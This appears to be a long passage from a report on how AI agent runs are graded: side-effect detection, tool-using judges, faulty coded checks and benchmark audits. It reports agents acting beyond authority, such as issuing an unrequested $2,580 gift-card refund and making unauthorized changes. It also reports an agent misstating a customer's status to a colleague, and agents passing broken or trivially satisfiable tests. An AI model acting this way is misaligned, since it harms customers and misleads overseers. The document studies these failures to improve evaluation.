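Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one requirement, depending on the model and the domain. On retail tasks, Mistral scored higher than Kimi under τ-bench's own measure but lower once the extra requirements applied.

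Cao and colleagues call these runs *corrupt successes*. Advani points out that they never overlap with false successes, because a false success doesn't reach the right final state.

In one corrupt success, a customer changed to a cheaper flight and asked for the refund on a travel certificate. The system rejected the certificate, so the agent sent $2,580 to the customer's gift card without asking. The reference solution also used the gift card, so the databases matched. In another, the agent found that a customer had regular membership but told the human colleague taking over the case that she was a Gold member. The run passed because no database row had changed, but the colleague might have given her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

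The 27–78% range covers more than side effects, because several of the requirements concern what the agent said. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 corrupt successes flagged on airline tasks and confirmed about 95% of them. Only about 50 of the 131 involved conduct that broke the policy, and that count includes improper offers as well as improper actions. The review covered only flagged runs, so it can't show how many violations the judge missed.

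A benchmark can instead include such requirements in its definition of success. Li and colleagues do some of this in Thinkingbox-Bench, a set of 507 business tasks with written policies. After each run, software extracts the side effects from the starting state, the final state and the record of the run. A run passes only if it passes every check for its task. For a retail refund, the checks cover the state of the order, the refund, and whether any unrelated customer or item changed. A run that cancelled the rug would therefore fail, but one that skipped an identity check could still pass unless a check covered that step. Claude Opus 5, the best of the 18 models tested, passed 66.5% of attempts. That figure doesn't separate failures caused by side effects from failures to finish the work.

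### Can a model judge recognize a side effect?

Model judges would be useful where nobody has written a list of allowed changes, but the best-known measurement is discouraging. Lù and colleagues asked model judges whether each web agent run had side effects and compared the answers with experts' labels. When the GPT-4o mini judge saw the final page as text, 7.2% of the runs it flagged had side effects according to the experts (precision), and it flagged 70.8% of the runs that did (recall). When it saw neither the text nor a screenshot of that page, its recall rose to 76.4% and its precision stayed the same.

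At 7.2% precision and 70.8% recall, a grader would catch about 71 of every 100 runs with real side effects and wrongly flag about 910 others. About one in 14 flagged runs would have a real side effect.

Part of the reason is that side effects were rare. The reported recall figures imply that the experts found side effects in 72 of the 1,106 test runs, or 6.5%. A judge that flagged runs at random would therefore have a precision of 6.5%, barely below that of GPT-4o mini. The last column of the table, calculated from the published figures, gives the share of runs without side effects that each judge flagged.

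| Judge and its view of the final page | Precision | Recall | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, text | 7.2% | 70.8% | 64% |
| GPT-4o mini, screenshot | 6.6% | 31.9% | 31% |
| GPT-4o, text | 7.7% | 91.7% | 77% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 14.1% | 44.4% | 19% |

When given a screenshot, GPT-4o mini flagged clean runs about as often as runs with side effects, so its verdicts carried almost no information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet distinguished between the two. If half of all runs had side effects and error rates stayed the same, Claude's precision would rise to about 70%, while GPT-4o mini, given the page's text, would reach only about 53%. The rarity of side effects therefore explains much of Claude's low precision, but GPT-4o mini would be a poor judge of side effects however common they were.

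The wording of the question probably made things worse. Lù and colleagues asked whether the agent performed "unnecessary actions that could lead to unintended side effects". Taken literally, this includes a pointless click that changed nothing, because the click could have had an effect. GPT-4o flagged about 78% of all runs, as one might expect if it counted every detour. The experts seem to have read the question more narrowly. Lù and colleagues give the example of an agent that buys several irrelevant products when the user wanted one.

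Some of the experts' labels may also be debatable. Lù and colleagues measured annotator agreement only on whether the agent succeeded, so nobody knows how often a second expert would have picked the same 72 runs.

No one seems to have repeated this test with judges from 2026, and newer results on related questions are mixed. Claude Opus 4.8's poor alignment ratings in Sun and colleagues' test suggest that using a stronger model may not be enough on its own.

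Cao and colleagues got a much better result from GPT-5. It flagged 171 cases as involving a harmful or disallowed action by an agent, and an automatic check confirmed that in 155 of them (91%) the agent had taken an action outside the task's expected list. This result is less impressive because GPT-5 also received the task's reference information and may simply have compared the actions with it. The check also doesn't measure recall. Still, GPT-5 had a written policy to apply, while the judges of web agents had to decide for themselves what counted as unnecessary.

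When a state comparison is available, it makes sense for code to find the unexplained changes and for a person or a model judge to decide only whether each one is acceptable. The judge then has a specific question to answer, such as whether the customer asked to cancel the rug order.

### Grading an action before it happens

A grade given after the run comes too late to stop a payment or an email. In SABench, 170 of the 421 unauthorized changes were visible outside the workspace.

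A grader can instead check each change before the software carries it out. The agent proposes a call, such as a $95 refund, and the grader compares it with the policy and the run so far. The software then executes the call, blocks it or asks a person. A list of allowed changes works the same way before execution as after it. But SABench uses lists written by hand for each task, and a real customer's request has no such list.

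A shop can write general rules instead, such as no refund above the price of the damaged item and no refund before an identity check. These would stop the $95 refund but might not prevent the rug's cancellation, because support agents normally cancel unsent items when the customer wants it. The grader also has less evidence at this stage, since the call's result isn't available yet and there is no way to tell whether the agent would have corrected the mistake itself.

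The main drawbacks of checking an agent's tool calls before they run are delay, the price of any extra model calls, and harmless actions that the grader blocks. If exposing private data is not a concern, a team can reduce all three by checking only the tool calls that change something and letting the agent read freely.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* gives some idea of how many task successes are lost when agents try to avoid side effects, although it tested agents that check themselves rather than a separate grader. One prompt told the agent to stop and ask before any external change or any change to something the user hadn't named. Another told it to list its intended changes before making them. Three models were tested with both prompts on 115 of the riskier tasks, 45 of which were ambiguous. The ambiguous tasks set no goal, so all the lost successes must come from the other 70. The counts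 below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Prompt | Runs with an unauthorized change (of 115) | Clear tasks completed (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 21 | 65 |
| GPT-5.4 | Ask first | 6 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 | List changes first | 15 | 60 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Standard | 29 | 63 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Ask first | 14 | 47 |
| Kimi K2.5 | List changes first | 23 | 55 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | Standard | 28 | 67 |
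| Qwen 3.5 Plus | Ask first | 8 | 52 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | List changes first | 15 | 65 |

Asking first reduced the number of runs with unauthorized changes by 52% to 71%. It also lowered goal completion by a reported 13 to 17 percentage points, but those averages include the 45 tasks on which an agent couldn't fail the goal. On the 70 clear tasks, goal completion fell by 21 to 27 points. Listing the changes first lowered goal completion less, but its reduction in unauthorized changes was statistically significant only for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

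Agents in a real service would probably fail fewer tasks than this. In the test, nobody answered the agent's question, so an agent that stopped to ask permission for a good action failed the task. A real customer could say yes, and the task would only be interrupted. The benefit could also be different with a separate grader, because a prompt can't force the agent to comply. Even when told to ask first, agents made unauthorized changes in 5% to 12% of runs.

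## Does it help if the grader can inspect the environment itself?

For most side-effect checks, a person has to specify for each task what the code should look up and which changes are acceptable. An *agentic judge* is a model judge that uses tools, much as the agent it grades does, to gather evidence itself before it gives a verdict.

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, define the difference formally. A fixed-context judge works only from what it receives:

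ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the item to grade, C is the supplied context, such as a rubric or a reference answer, and ŷ is the verdict. An agentic judge goes through a loop first:

a_t ~ π(· | s_t)

o_t = Ω(a_t)

s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)

ŷ = g(s_T)

The state s_t is all the information the judge has after t checks, starting with the item and its context. The policy π chooses the next check a_t, and Ω carries it out and returns the result o_t. The function u adds this result to the state, and after T checks g turns the final state into a verdict. The policy can follow a fixed list of checks or choose each one based on earlier results.

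Such a judge can detect a fault that leaves the agent's reply unchanged, but only if it chooses a check that reveals the fault.

### One inspection of the refund

Suppose the support agent refunded the whole $95 order but told the customer that it had refunded $40 for the lamp.

| What the judge does | What comes back | What the judge now knows |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the request, the policy and the reply | The text it was given | The agent claims a $40 refund |
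| Queries the orders table | Lamp $40, rug $55 | The refund should be $40 |
| Queries the refunds table | One row, for $95 | The refund is $55 too large |
| Compares and decides | – | The run fails |

A coded check would catch this mistake too, and faster. But the judge writes its own queries, so nobody has to write them in advance, and the same judge could grade a request to change a delivery address by querying other tables. However, it finds only the errors it looks for. For example, a judge that stopped after confirming a $40 refund was correct would miss a cancelled rug order. And unless the shop's database records identity checks, the judge still needs the trajectory to tell whether the agent checked identity before the payment.

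*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) gives an example in which the trajectory looks harmless. An agent sends the requested slides to the requested mailing group, but one address in the group belongs to someone outside the company. Only the group's membership list shows this, so a judge can find the address by querying the list but not by reading the trajectory.

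### What tools add to a judge's accuracy

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of letting the grader inspect the environment in *AJ-Bench*, using 155 tasks and 516 trajectories. The tasks cover web search, data systems (files and Postgres databases) and graphical interfaces (PowerPoint, Word and Excel). For the data systems, the researchers prompted the grader to check the current state and verify that the expected changes exist and are correct.

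The agents had finished long before the judges started, so Shi and colleagues rebuilt the final state of each file, database and graphical task by *replay*. They started a fresh copy of the environment and executed the agent's recorded actions in order. This works only if the same actions always produce the same results, so they removed tasks with unpredictable pop-up windows. Replay could also restore the simulated shop to regrade an old refund, but replaying the refund against a real payment service would pay the customer again.

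The main measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with successful work as the positive class. Access to tools raised F1 by about 0.13, to 0.72 for GPT-5 mini and 0.77 for DeepSeek V3.2. The error rates in the table are averages over the benchmark's seven categories. Both they and the last row were calculated from the published figures.

| Judge | F1 | Failures wrongly passed | Successes wrongly failed |
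|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, no tools | 0.59 | 37% | 42% |
| GPT-5 mini, tools | 0.72 | 26% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no tools | 0.64 | 38% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, tools | 0.77 | 34% | 15% |
| Always "pass" | 0.67 | 100% | 0% |

A judge that passed everything would get a higher F1 than either model did without tools, because F1 gives no direct credit for failing bad work. The error rates are therefore more useful. Tools halved the share of successful runs that DeepSeek wrongly failed, but barely reduced the share of failed runs that it wrongly passed. On the database tasks, it still passed 57% of failed runs, even though it could query the database. A shop worried about missing refunds would gain much less from the tools than the F1 suggests.

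The benefit also depends on the kind of task. F1 rose by 25 to 31 points on PowerPoint tasks but by only 2 to 6 points on Postgres tasks. This is probably because the grader can already tell what a database command changes by reading it in the trajectory, but can tell very little from a click at some position on a slide.

Using a stronger model can help as much as adding tools. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.75 without tools, higher than GPT-5 mini with them. In a smaller test, tools lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 on file tasks from 0.70 to 0.63. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may inspect the environment better, but it isn't safe to assume that tools always help.

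### Why judges with tools still make mistakes

Shi and colleagues sorted their DeepSeek judge's errors into four types: calling no tool, calling the wrong tool, misreading a tool's output, and reasoning badly from correct evidence. The first two were usually minor causes. With the model's extended reasoning turned off, the last two accounted for between 78% and 100% of errors in each category.

In one task, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder, but it left one copy of each in the original folder. The judge found those copies and concluded that the instruction probably covered them too, but it passed the run because the agent's interpretation seemed defensible. In another task, the agent had to fix a bug in a program and changed the wrong line. The judge read the whole file and studied the agent's change at length, but never examined the line with the bug.

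Longer reasoning did not reliably fix such errors. GPT-5 mini's F1 rose from 0.72 at low reasoning effort to 0.76 at medium, then fell to 0.74 at high. Allowing the judge more rounds of inspection helped, mostly when it had previously had very few.

### The original coding study

In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) popularized the idea of using agents to judge agents. They gave three coding agents 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total, such as saving a chart in a particular folder. Three people graded whether each agent met every requirement, then debated their disagreements until they reached consensus. The table shows how often each judge agreed with that consensus.

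| Judge | MetaGPT's work | GPT-Pilot's work | OpenHands' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge, no trajectory | 84.2% | 65.3% | 60.4% |
| Agentic judge, no trajectory | 88.5% | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| Model judge, with trajectory | 68.9% | 71.9% | 70.8% |
| Agentic judge, with trajectory | 92.1% | 86.6% | 90.2% |
| Average of the three people | 89.3% | 84.9% | 85.7% |

The plain judge's 84.2% on MetaGPT's work is about six points better than always answering "no", which would have scored 78% because MetaGPT met only 22% of the requirements. On OpenHands' work, always answering "no" would have scored 57%, so the agentic judge's 90% is a large improvement over that baseline.

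Most of that improvement came from finding and opening the right files. On OpenHands' work, a version of the judge that could only answer questions about the requirements reached 65.0%. Adding a map of the project raised this to 76.0%, adding the ability to read files raised it to 82.2%, and adding the ability to locate the files relevant to each requirement raised it to 90.4%. Zhuge and colleagues also tried giving the judge a memory of its earlier verdicts, but one wrong verdict then led to others, so they left it out.

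The agentic judge cost $30.58 for the full evaluation, about the same as the plain judge's $29.63, because it selected what to read. It took 118 minutes, compared with 11 minutes for the plain judge and 86.5 hours for the three people.

### When an answer needs inspection too

An agentic judge can also be useful for grading answers. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) has 130 tasks in which a research agent searches the live web and writes an answer with citations. The answer may be a list of furniture with prices and links, so the judge has to open the linked pages to check whether they support it.

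Each task has its own judging script, built around a tree of requirements with 50 nodes on average. The ends of the tree are simple questions, such as whether a page shows the stated price. Some requirements are critical, and if one fails, its whole branch scores zero. For example, a wardrobe that is over budget gets no credit for being the right color. Otherwise, the branch's score is the average of its non-critical parts, or 1 if all its parts are critical and pass.

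A person checked 720 of the judges' individual verdicts, covering two answers to each of 15 tasks, and disagreed with 35. A developer of the judges then reviewed the disagreements with the evaluator and attributed 27 to human error and one to conflicting sources. The remaining seven were the judges' mistakes, so their accuracy was 99.03%. Four of these mistakes happened because the automated browser had not opened a collapsed section of a page that contained the relevant text.

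These results are much better than those in *AJ-Bench*, but the judges had an easier job. People had already decided what each judge should look for, and had spent at least 1,000 hours building the tasks and scripts. Accuracy was measured per question rather than per answer, so even seven mistakes across 30 answers could have changed several total scores. The review covered only disagreements, so it would have missed any error that the person and the judge shared.

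### Reading the code or using the page

A judge that operates a website may make a mistake while using it and conclude that the website is broken. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 502 cases. In each, the judge had to decide whether a generated web page could perform a particular function. One judge, UI-TARS-1.5, operated the page, and two others read only its code. A working function counts as a positive.

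| Judge | Evidence | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 | Operates the page | 82.4% | 70.3% | 75.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reads the code | 72.1% | 90.0% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Reads the code | 69.6% | 93.5% | 73.7% |

The code readers found most working functions, but also accepted code that looked relevant but did not work. UI-TARS made this mistake less often, but reported about 30% of working functions as broken, sometimes because it could not navigate the page. Part of the difference may come from the models rather than the evidence, since no model did both jobs. UI-TARS is also an old agent.

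Li, Zheng and colleagues then combined the two approaches for tests of interactive behavior, accepting a function if either judge accepted it. When choosing the better of two websites, this raised agreement with human experts from 65.0% to 66.2% for GPT-4.1, and from 66.3% to 67.6% for DeepSeek-V3. The small gain makes sense, because the combined method accepts some working functions that UI-TARS failed to operate, but also accepts the code readers' false passes.

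In the refund example, a judge that clicks through the shop's admin site could fail to find the refunds page and conclude that no refund exists. Querying the database directly avoids this problem, though a badly written query can also miss the refund.

### What can go wrong during an inspection

A live website may change between the agent's visit and the judge's. Shi and colleagues excluded shopping and travel searches because prices and links change quickly, so two judges could reach different verdicts on the same answer. Saved copies would help, but only if they include the pages the judge later needs to open.

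The judge can also change what it inspects. For example, a judge that finds no refund might issue one while testing whether refunds work, then find that refund in a later check. In *VeriCUA* (2026), the judge sends a separate agent, the probe, into the first agent's environment. The probe has instructions to inspect the environment without completing or repairing the task. But each inspection starts from the state the previous one left, so an accidental change would affect all later evidence.

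A different paper also named *VeriCUA* (2026) instead lets the judge examine a frozen snapshot of the machine and abstain if the evidence is insufficient. A shop can get similar protection by giving its judge a read-only database account. Some faults appear only when somebody acts, so *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) has its judge plan with read-only tools but create test situations by talking and acting in the simulated world, as the other agents do.

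Reading files and web pages also has risks, because they can contain instructions aimed at the judge. The survey by You and colleagues lists this and unintended side effects among the dangers of giving judges tools, and recommends limited permissions and clear rules for stopping.

Each check also takes time, and often money. Shi and colleagues could afford to run their full test with tools on only two models. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reduces the work by starting with the final screenshot and a summary of the run. The judge looks at earlier screenshots only if it needs them, and it runs shell commands or Python, or operates the computer, only if the screenshots are not enough. However, a convincing final screenshot can lead the judge to stop before it has checked any files.

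### Should the same judge inspect everything?

You et al. compared five agentic judges with three ordinary ones on benchmarks where the judge picks the better of two answers. The ordinary judges were models trained to reason before choosing.

| Benchmark | TIR-Judge (agentic) | Four other agentic judges | Three ordinary judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 89.1% | 52.0–87.6% | 80.1–86.0% |
| RM-Bench | 83.7% | 50.2–66.9% | 70.4–73.9% |
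| JudgeBench | 66.7% | 44.8–51.9% | 64.6–67.7% |

Only TIR-Judge, which can run code while judging, did consistently well, though it only matched the ordinary judges on JudgeBench. The other four fell behind all three ordinary judges on two of the benchmarks. The benefit of running code was also uneven. TIR-Judge led on RM-Bench's mathematics questions, with 91.9% against at most 83.9% for the ordinary judges, but it scored 71.8% on JudgeBench's mathematics questions, where two of the ordinary judges exceeded 82%.

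This comparison is weak evidence about judges that inspect an environment, because the answers are fixed texts with no database behind them. Most of the models also have only 7 or 8 billion parameters and were trained differently. The survey's definition of an agentic judge also includes groups of judges that check separate aspects of an answer without looking anything up.

The results count against inspecting every item in the same way. When a criterion depends only on wording, such as the tone of an apology, tools add delay and more chances to make a mistake. To check a cited page or a payment, the judge needs access to the page or the refunds table. One system can handle both kinds of criteria by setting tool access separately for each criterion. In a single refund run, it can grade the apology from the text alone and the payment by inspecting the refunds table.

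A judge needs separate validation for comparing answers and for checking an agent's work in the environment, even if the same model does both. A judge that scores well on pairs of answers may still query the wrong table, or pass a run when the table contradicts what the agent reported.

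## When do coded checks give the wrong grade?

Coded checks need validation as much as model judges do, because their grades can be consistent and still wrong. A check can fail valid work that its author did not foresee, as the checks in *AgentRewardBench* did with 44% of successful web runs. It can also pass work that satisfies the test without completing the task.

### A test that rejects a correct refund

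Suppose the customer with the broken lamp paid for the $95 order with a $25 gift card and a credit card. Shop policy allows a refund to either. The test writer creates a reference solution that refunds $40 to the credit card. After looking at the resulting database, the test writer codes a check that requires exactly one new refund on the order, for $40.

An agent verifies the customer and asks where the money should go. At the customer's request, it returns $25 to the gift card and $15 to the credit card. This is a correct refund of $40, but it creates two rows in the refunds table, neither for $40, so the run fails.

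The author could instead require the new refunds on the order to add up to $40. The table compares that version with the original and with a third that also checks where the money went. Wrong grades are in bold.

| Run | Correct? | One refund of $40 | Refunds add up to $40 | Refunds add up to $40 and go to the gift card or credit card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 to the credit card (reference solution) | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
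| $25 to the gift card, $15 to the credit card | Yes | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |
| No refund | No | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| $95 to the credit card | No | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| $40 to another customer's card | No | **Pass** | **Pass** | Fail |

The original check wrongly fails one of the five runs and wrongly passes another. Adding up the refunds fixes the wrong failure but not the wrong pass. The third version grades all five correctly, but it would still pass an agent that also cancelled the rug. If the shop later starts offering store credit, this version will fail agents that correctly use it.

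### Why actions are harder to check

Tasks that involve actions usually have many valid routes, and often several valid end states, whereas a quiz question usually has one right answer that its author can write down. In *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 19 models wrote coded checks for 222 tasks, using only the instructions and environment that an agent doing the task would get. For one banking task, GPT-6 Astra's check listed the permitted tools but left out a read-only query that the task allowed. The check treated the query as an unrelated change and rejected all nine valid solutions.

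On average, checks written by the models accepted 79% of valid solutions when the solution was a set of tool calls compared with the request, 40% when it was a code change, and 28% when the checks covered an agent's interactions or the state it left behind. People may write better checks than these models, but they also have to foresee every valid way to do the task.

A coded check can also start giving the wrong grade when its environment changes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld. Many of the checks looked for particular page elements, which disappeared when the site changed its layout. Across the 46 tasks, one agent's measured success rate was 28 percentage points too low.

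Tests also tend to cover only part of the state. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-processing task whose check compares five totals but not the customer assigned to each transaction. It gives full marks to a solution that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer". *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found a tool in MedAgentBench, the simulated health records, that reports a change to the records without making it. The grader relies on the tool's report, so it can't detect that the change is missing. The audit does not link this defect to any published score.

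### Two audits of coding tests

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of a bug, and hidden tests grade its fix. OpenAI created the set in 2024 to avoid bad tests, and three experts independently reviewed each of the 1,699 problems the 500 were chosen from.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of the 500. These were problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138:

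- In 35.5%, the tests required details of the implementation that the description left open. One test imported a function named `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so many valid repairs failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functionality. One description covered a single fault in a mathematics function, while the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

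The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only 138 of the 500 problems and chose ones that a model often failed. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500.

Tests that are too strict can also distort model rankings. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. A model that had never seen the project could write an equally good fix and fail.

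OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then ran tests and inspected the code for these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the total). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

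Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models pass 80.3% of the public tasks, or about 587. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of those passes must be on broken tasks. The engineers counted more broken tasks, which raises the minimum to 105. Some of these passes may be lucky guesses or remembered solutions. Others may be incomplete repairs that passed because the test checks too little, which is one of the four faults OpenAI looked for. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all public tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

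Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models passed by copying solutions from the projects' saved history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### The agent that did nothing

Zhu and colleagues used problems like these to write a checklist for people who build agent benchmarks. It separates *task validity*, which means that an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to measure, from *outcome validity*, which means that a passing grade indicates success. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity.

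A well-known example comes from the airline tasks in τ-bench. In 38% of these tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returned empty responses passed all of these tasks and scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. An agent could pass another 2% of the airline tasks by printing the entire database, because the check only searched the reply for certain text.

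For checks that compare final states, the checklist has three items. The check's author should accept every end state a successful agent could reach, include parts of the environment that should stay the same, and make the target complex enough that a trivial change won't match it. None of these items fixes the airline tasks, where leaving the database alone is correct. A proper refusal and silence both leave the database unchanged, so the grader also has to check the text of the reply.

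The problem persisted after the checklist came out. Zhang and colleagues found 24 airline tasks in the newer tau2-bench for which the reference solution changes nothing. An agent that does nothing gets full marks on 23 of them.

### Are checks usually too strict or too lenient?

Most of the faults OpenAI found made the tests too strict. Zhang and colleagues audited six agent benchmarks and mostly found the opposite. They tested the checks by running solutions whose correctness they already knew. For each of 146 tasks in tau2-bench, they started with the reference solution and made three other kinds of run from it:

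- an empty run, which should fail;
- *near-misses*, which leave out one step or slightly change one value, and should fail;
- *equivalents*, which add something harmless, such as an extra read-only query, and should pass.

The checks graded every run correctly on 89 tasks. On 33 others, they failed the empty run but passed at least one near-miss, and caught 53% of the near-misses on average. The remaining 24 are the airline tasks that require no change.

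These audits probably got different results because they examined different kinds of cases. Checking problems that models keep failing helps find tests that are too strict, while submitting deliberately wrong solutions helps find lenient ones. No check in tau2-bench rejected an equivalent solution, but the equivalents were nearly identical to the reference. A refund split between two cards differs from its reference much more than a run with one extra query does.

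Developers may also miss some errors in their own checks. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the graders for its coding benchmark, of which 24 caused wrong failures and two caused wrong passes. In all but one case, the developers had at first blamed the model. A wrong pass doesn't look like a problem, so there may have been more that nobody found.

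### Wrong answer keys in mathematics

Code can also grade answers incorrectly. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and software compares that answer with the known solution. Many of the answers are large numbers or complex mathematical objects, so the model is unlikely to guess them correctly.

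Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 correction that addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem before release, and after second reviews of a random sample, Epoch had estimated that only about one problem in 20 contained an error. An AI-assisted review later flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May. People then reviewed the problems thoroughly before Epoch released the new version.

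Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model scored higher on the corrected version, though the rankings stayed similar. This suggests that the old version had often marked correct answers wrong. The code may have compared the two numbers correctly and still given the wrong grade because one of them was wrong.

A mathematics problem is easier to repair than a refund task because its wording and solution stay right once they are corrected. With a correct reference solution for a refund task, the author still has to work out which other refunds are acceptable, and the shop may later change its policy.

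### How to test a check

The easiest precaution is to run a reference solution, as Anthropic recommends. This catches impossible tasks, broken environments and checks that reject everything. It would have caught most of the wrong failures in *VerifierBench*. In records from nine of the models, Yin and colleagues traced 88% to 96% of wrong failures to checks that failed every solution. But running a reference solution doesn't test whether a check accepts other valid routes, and the one-refund check in the lamp example accepts its own reference solution.

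Running an agent that does nothing is just as easy, and would have exposed the faulty checks in the airline tasks. This test doesn't catch checks that are only slightly too lenient, such as the 33 in tau2-bench that passed a nearly correct attempt.

Near-misses and equivalents are therefore worth the extra work, although they cover only the mistakes and alternatives somebody thought of. Yin and colleagues also use *mutation testing*, altering one condition in a check to see whether any test solution gets a different grade. If none does, the test solutions never exercised that condition. The method can't reveal a condition the check's author forgot to write, such as a rule that the money must go to the right customer.

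People can review cases where a coded check disagrees with other evidence. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), reviewers look at every run that the check marked as a failure. They change the grade to a success only if the agent demonstrably completed the task and the check was at fault, for example because it required an exact string. They give the most weight to the state of the environment, which the agent's own account can never override. This catches wrong failures, but the reviewers don't open the runs that passed, so their corrections can only raise the success rate.

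*TestJack* (2026) addresses the opposite error, in which faulty code passes. One AI agent examines a coding run that passed and writes new tests that demonstrate faults in it. A second agent compares these tests with the task's instructions and decides which to keep, since new tests can also be too strict.

Comparing several solutions can also reveal a wrong answer key. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* recommends investigating the key when independently written programs agree with each other but not with it. This won't help when the programs all share the same mistake.

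Another option is to replace a strict check with a model judge, as *Surfer 2* (2025) did for WebArena, partly so that harmless differences in wording would no longer fail a run. But model judges make different errors. Zhang and colleagues tested the model judge of MCP-Atlas, another agent benchmark, on 500 tasks. It changed its verdict on 72 tasks when it graded identical input twice, and rejected a correct paraphrase on 47. Its instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off, a limit that a single line of code would apply correctly every time, but the judge failed values 4% off on 100 tasks and passed values 6% off on 40.

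### Checking what the agent looked at

Code can also check an agent's procedure. Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, grades agents that answer questions from a company's records. Each question comes with a *contract*, which states where the agent must look, which records it may use, and the latest date they may have. It doesn't prescribe a sequence of steps. Software compares the contract with the agent's recorded searches and calculates a score:

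S = (w_a × answer score + w_t × trajectory score) × (1 − v)²

The weights w_a and w_t depend on the type of question, and v is the rate at which the agent's tool calls broke the access or date rules. An agent with a v of 25% keeps 56% of its score.

One question asked whether a certain page had been created on a certain day. The agent said no without opening the page, which did exist. Its answer scored 0.000 and its trajectory 0.273. Questions of this type weight the answer at 0.3 and the trajectory at 0.7, and there were no violations, so the final score was 0.191. Two model judges scored the same response 0.90 and 0.85.

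The comparison is less damaging to model judges than it looks, because the judges received only the question and the response and could not see what the agent had opened. The answer was also wrong, as were the answers in Flynt's other two worked examples, and an ordinary answer key would have caught all three. None of the examples shows an agent reaching a correct answer through forbidden evidence, which is the case that most needs this kind of check.

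GroundEval can detect skipped searches, access to forbidden records and unsupported claims that something doesn't exist, but it can't check whether the agent understood what it opened. It drafts each contract from an observed agent run, so a person has to add any necessary step that the agent skipped.

The evidence is also limited to 96 questions about one simulated company, with one model as the agent, and Flynt reports no comparison with human graders. On questions about whether something had happened, the agent's average answer score was lower with search tools (0.359) than without access to any records (0.487). The agent may have searched badly, but this is also a good reason to recheck the answer key.

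For the refund, a contract could require the agent to open the order and the refund policy before it pays. This would catch an agent that guessed $40 and happened to be right. But if the shop had already put the policy in the agent's instructions, the agent would have no reason to open it, and the check would reject another correct refund.

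## Can each step be graded, and how do errors add up over a long run?

A GroundEval contract can require an agent to open the refund policy before it pays, but it doesn't grade the agent's other steps. *Process grading* scores how the agent reached a result, usually one step at a time, while *outcome grading* scores only the result. Step grades can show a developer where a failed run went wrong, or let software stop the agent before it sends a wrong payment. But the judge can misgrade any step, so it is more likely to make at least one mistake over a run of 100 steps than over a short one.

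### What is a step, and what can the judge know about it?

Researchers divide runs in different ways. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) has judges grade each message or tool call that the agent's model produces. *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) grades each turn, which its records divide into the agent's thought, its action and what it observed. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies computer-using agents, and one of its steps can contain several clicks and keystrokes. Kimi K3 averaged 42 steps per task there and MiniMax M3 averaged 201, so an error rate per step means little unless we know how large the steps are.

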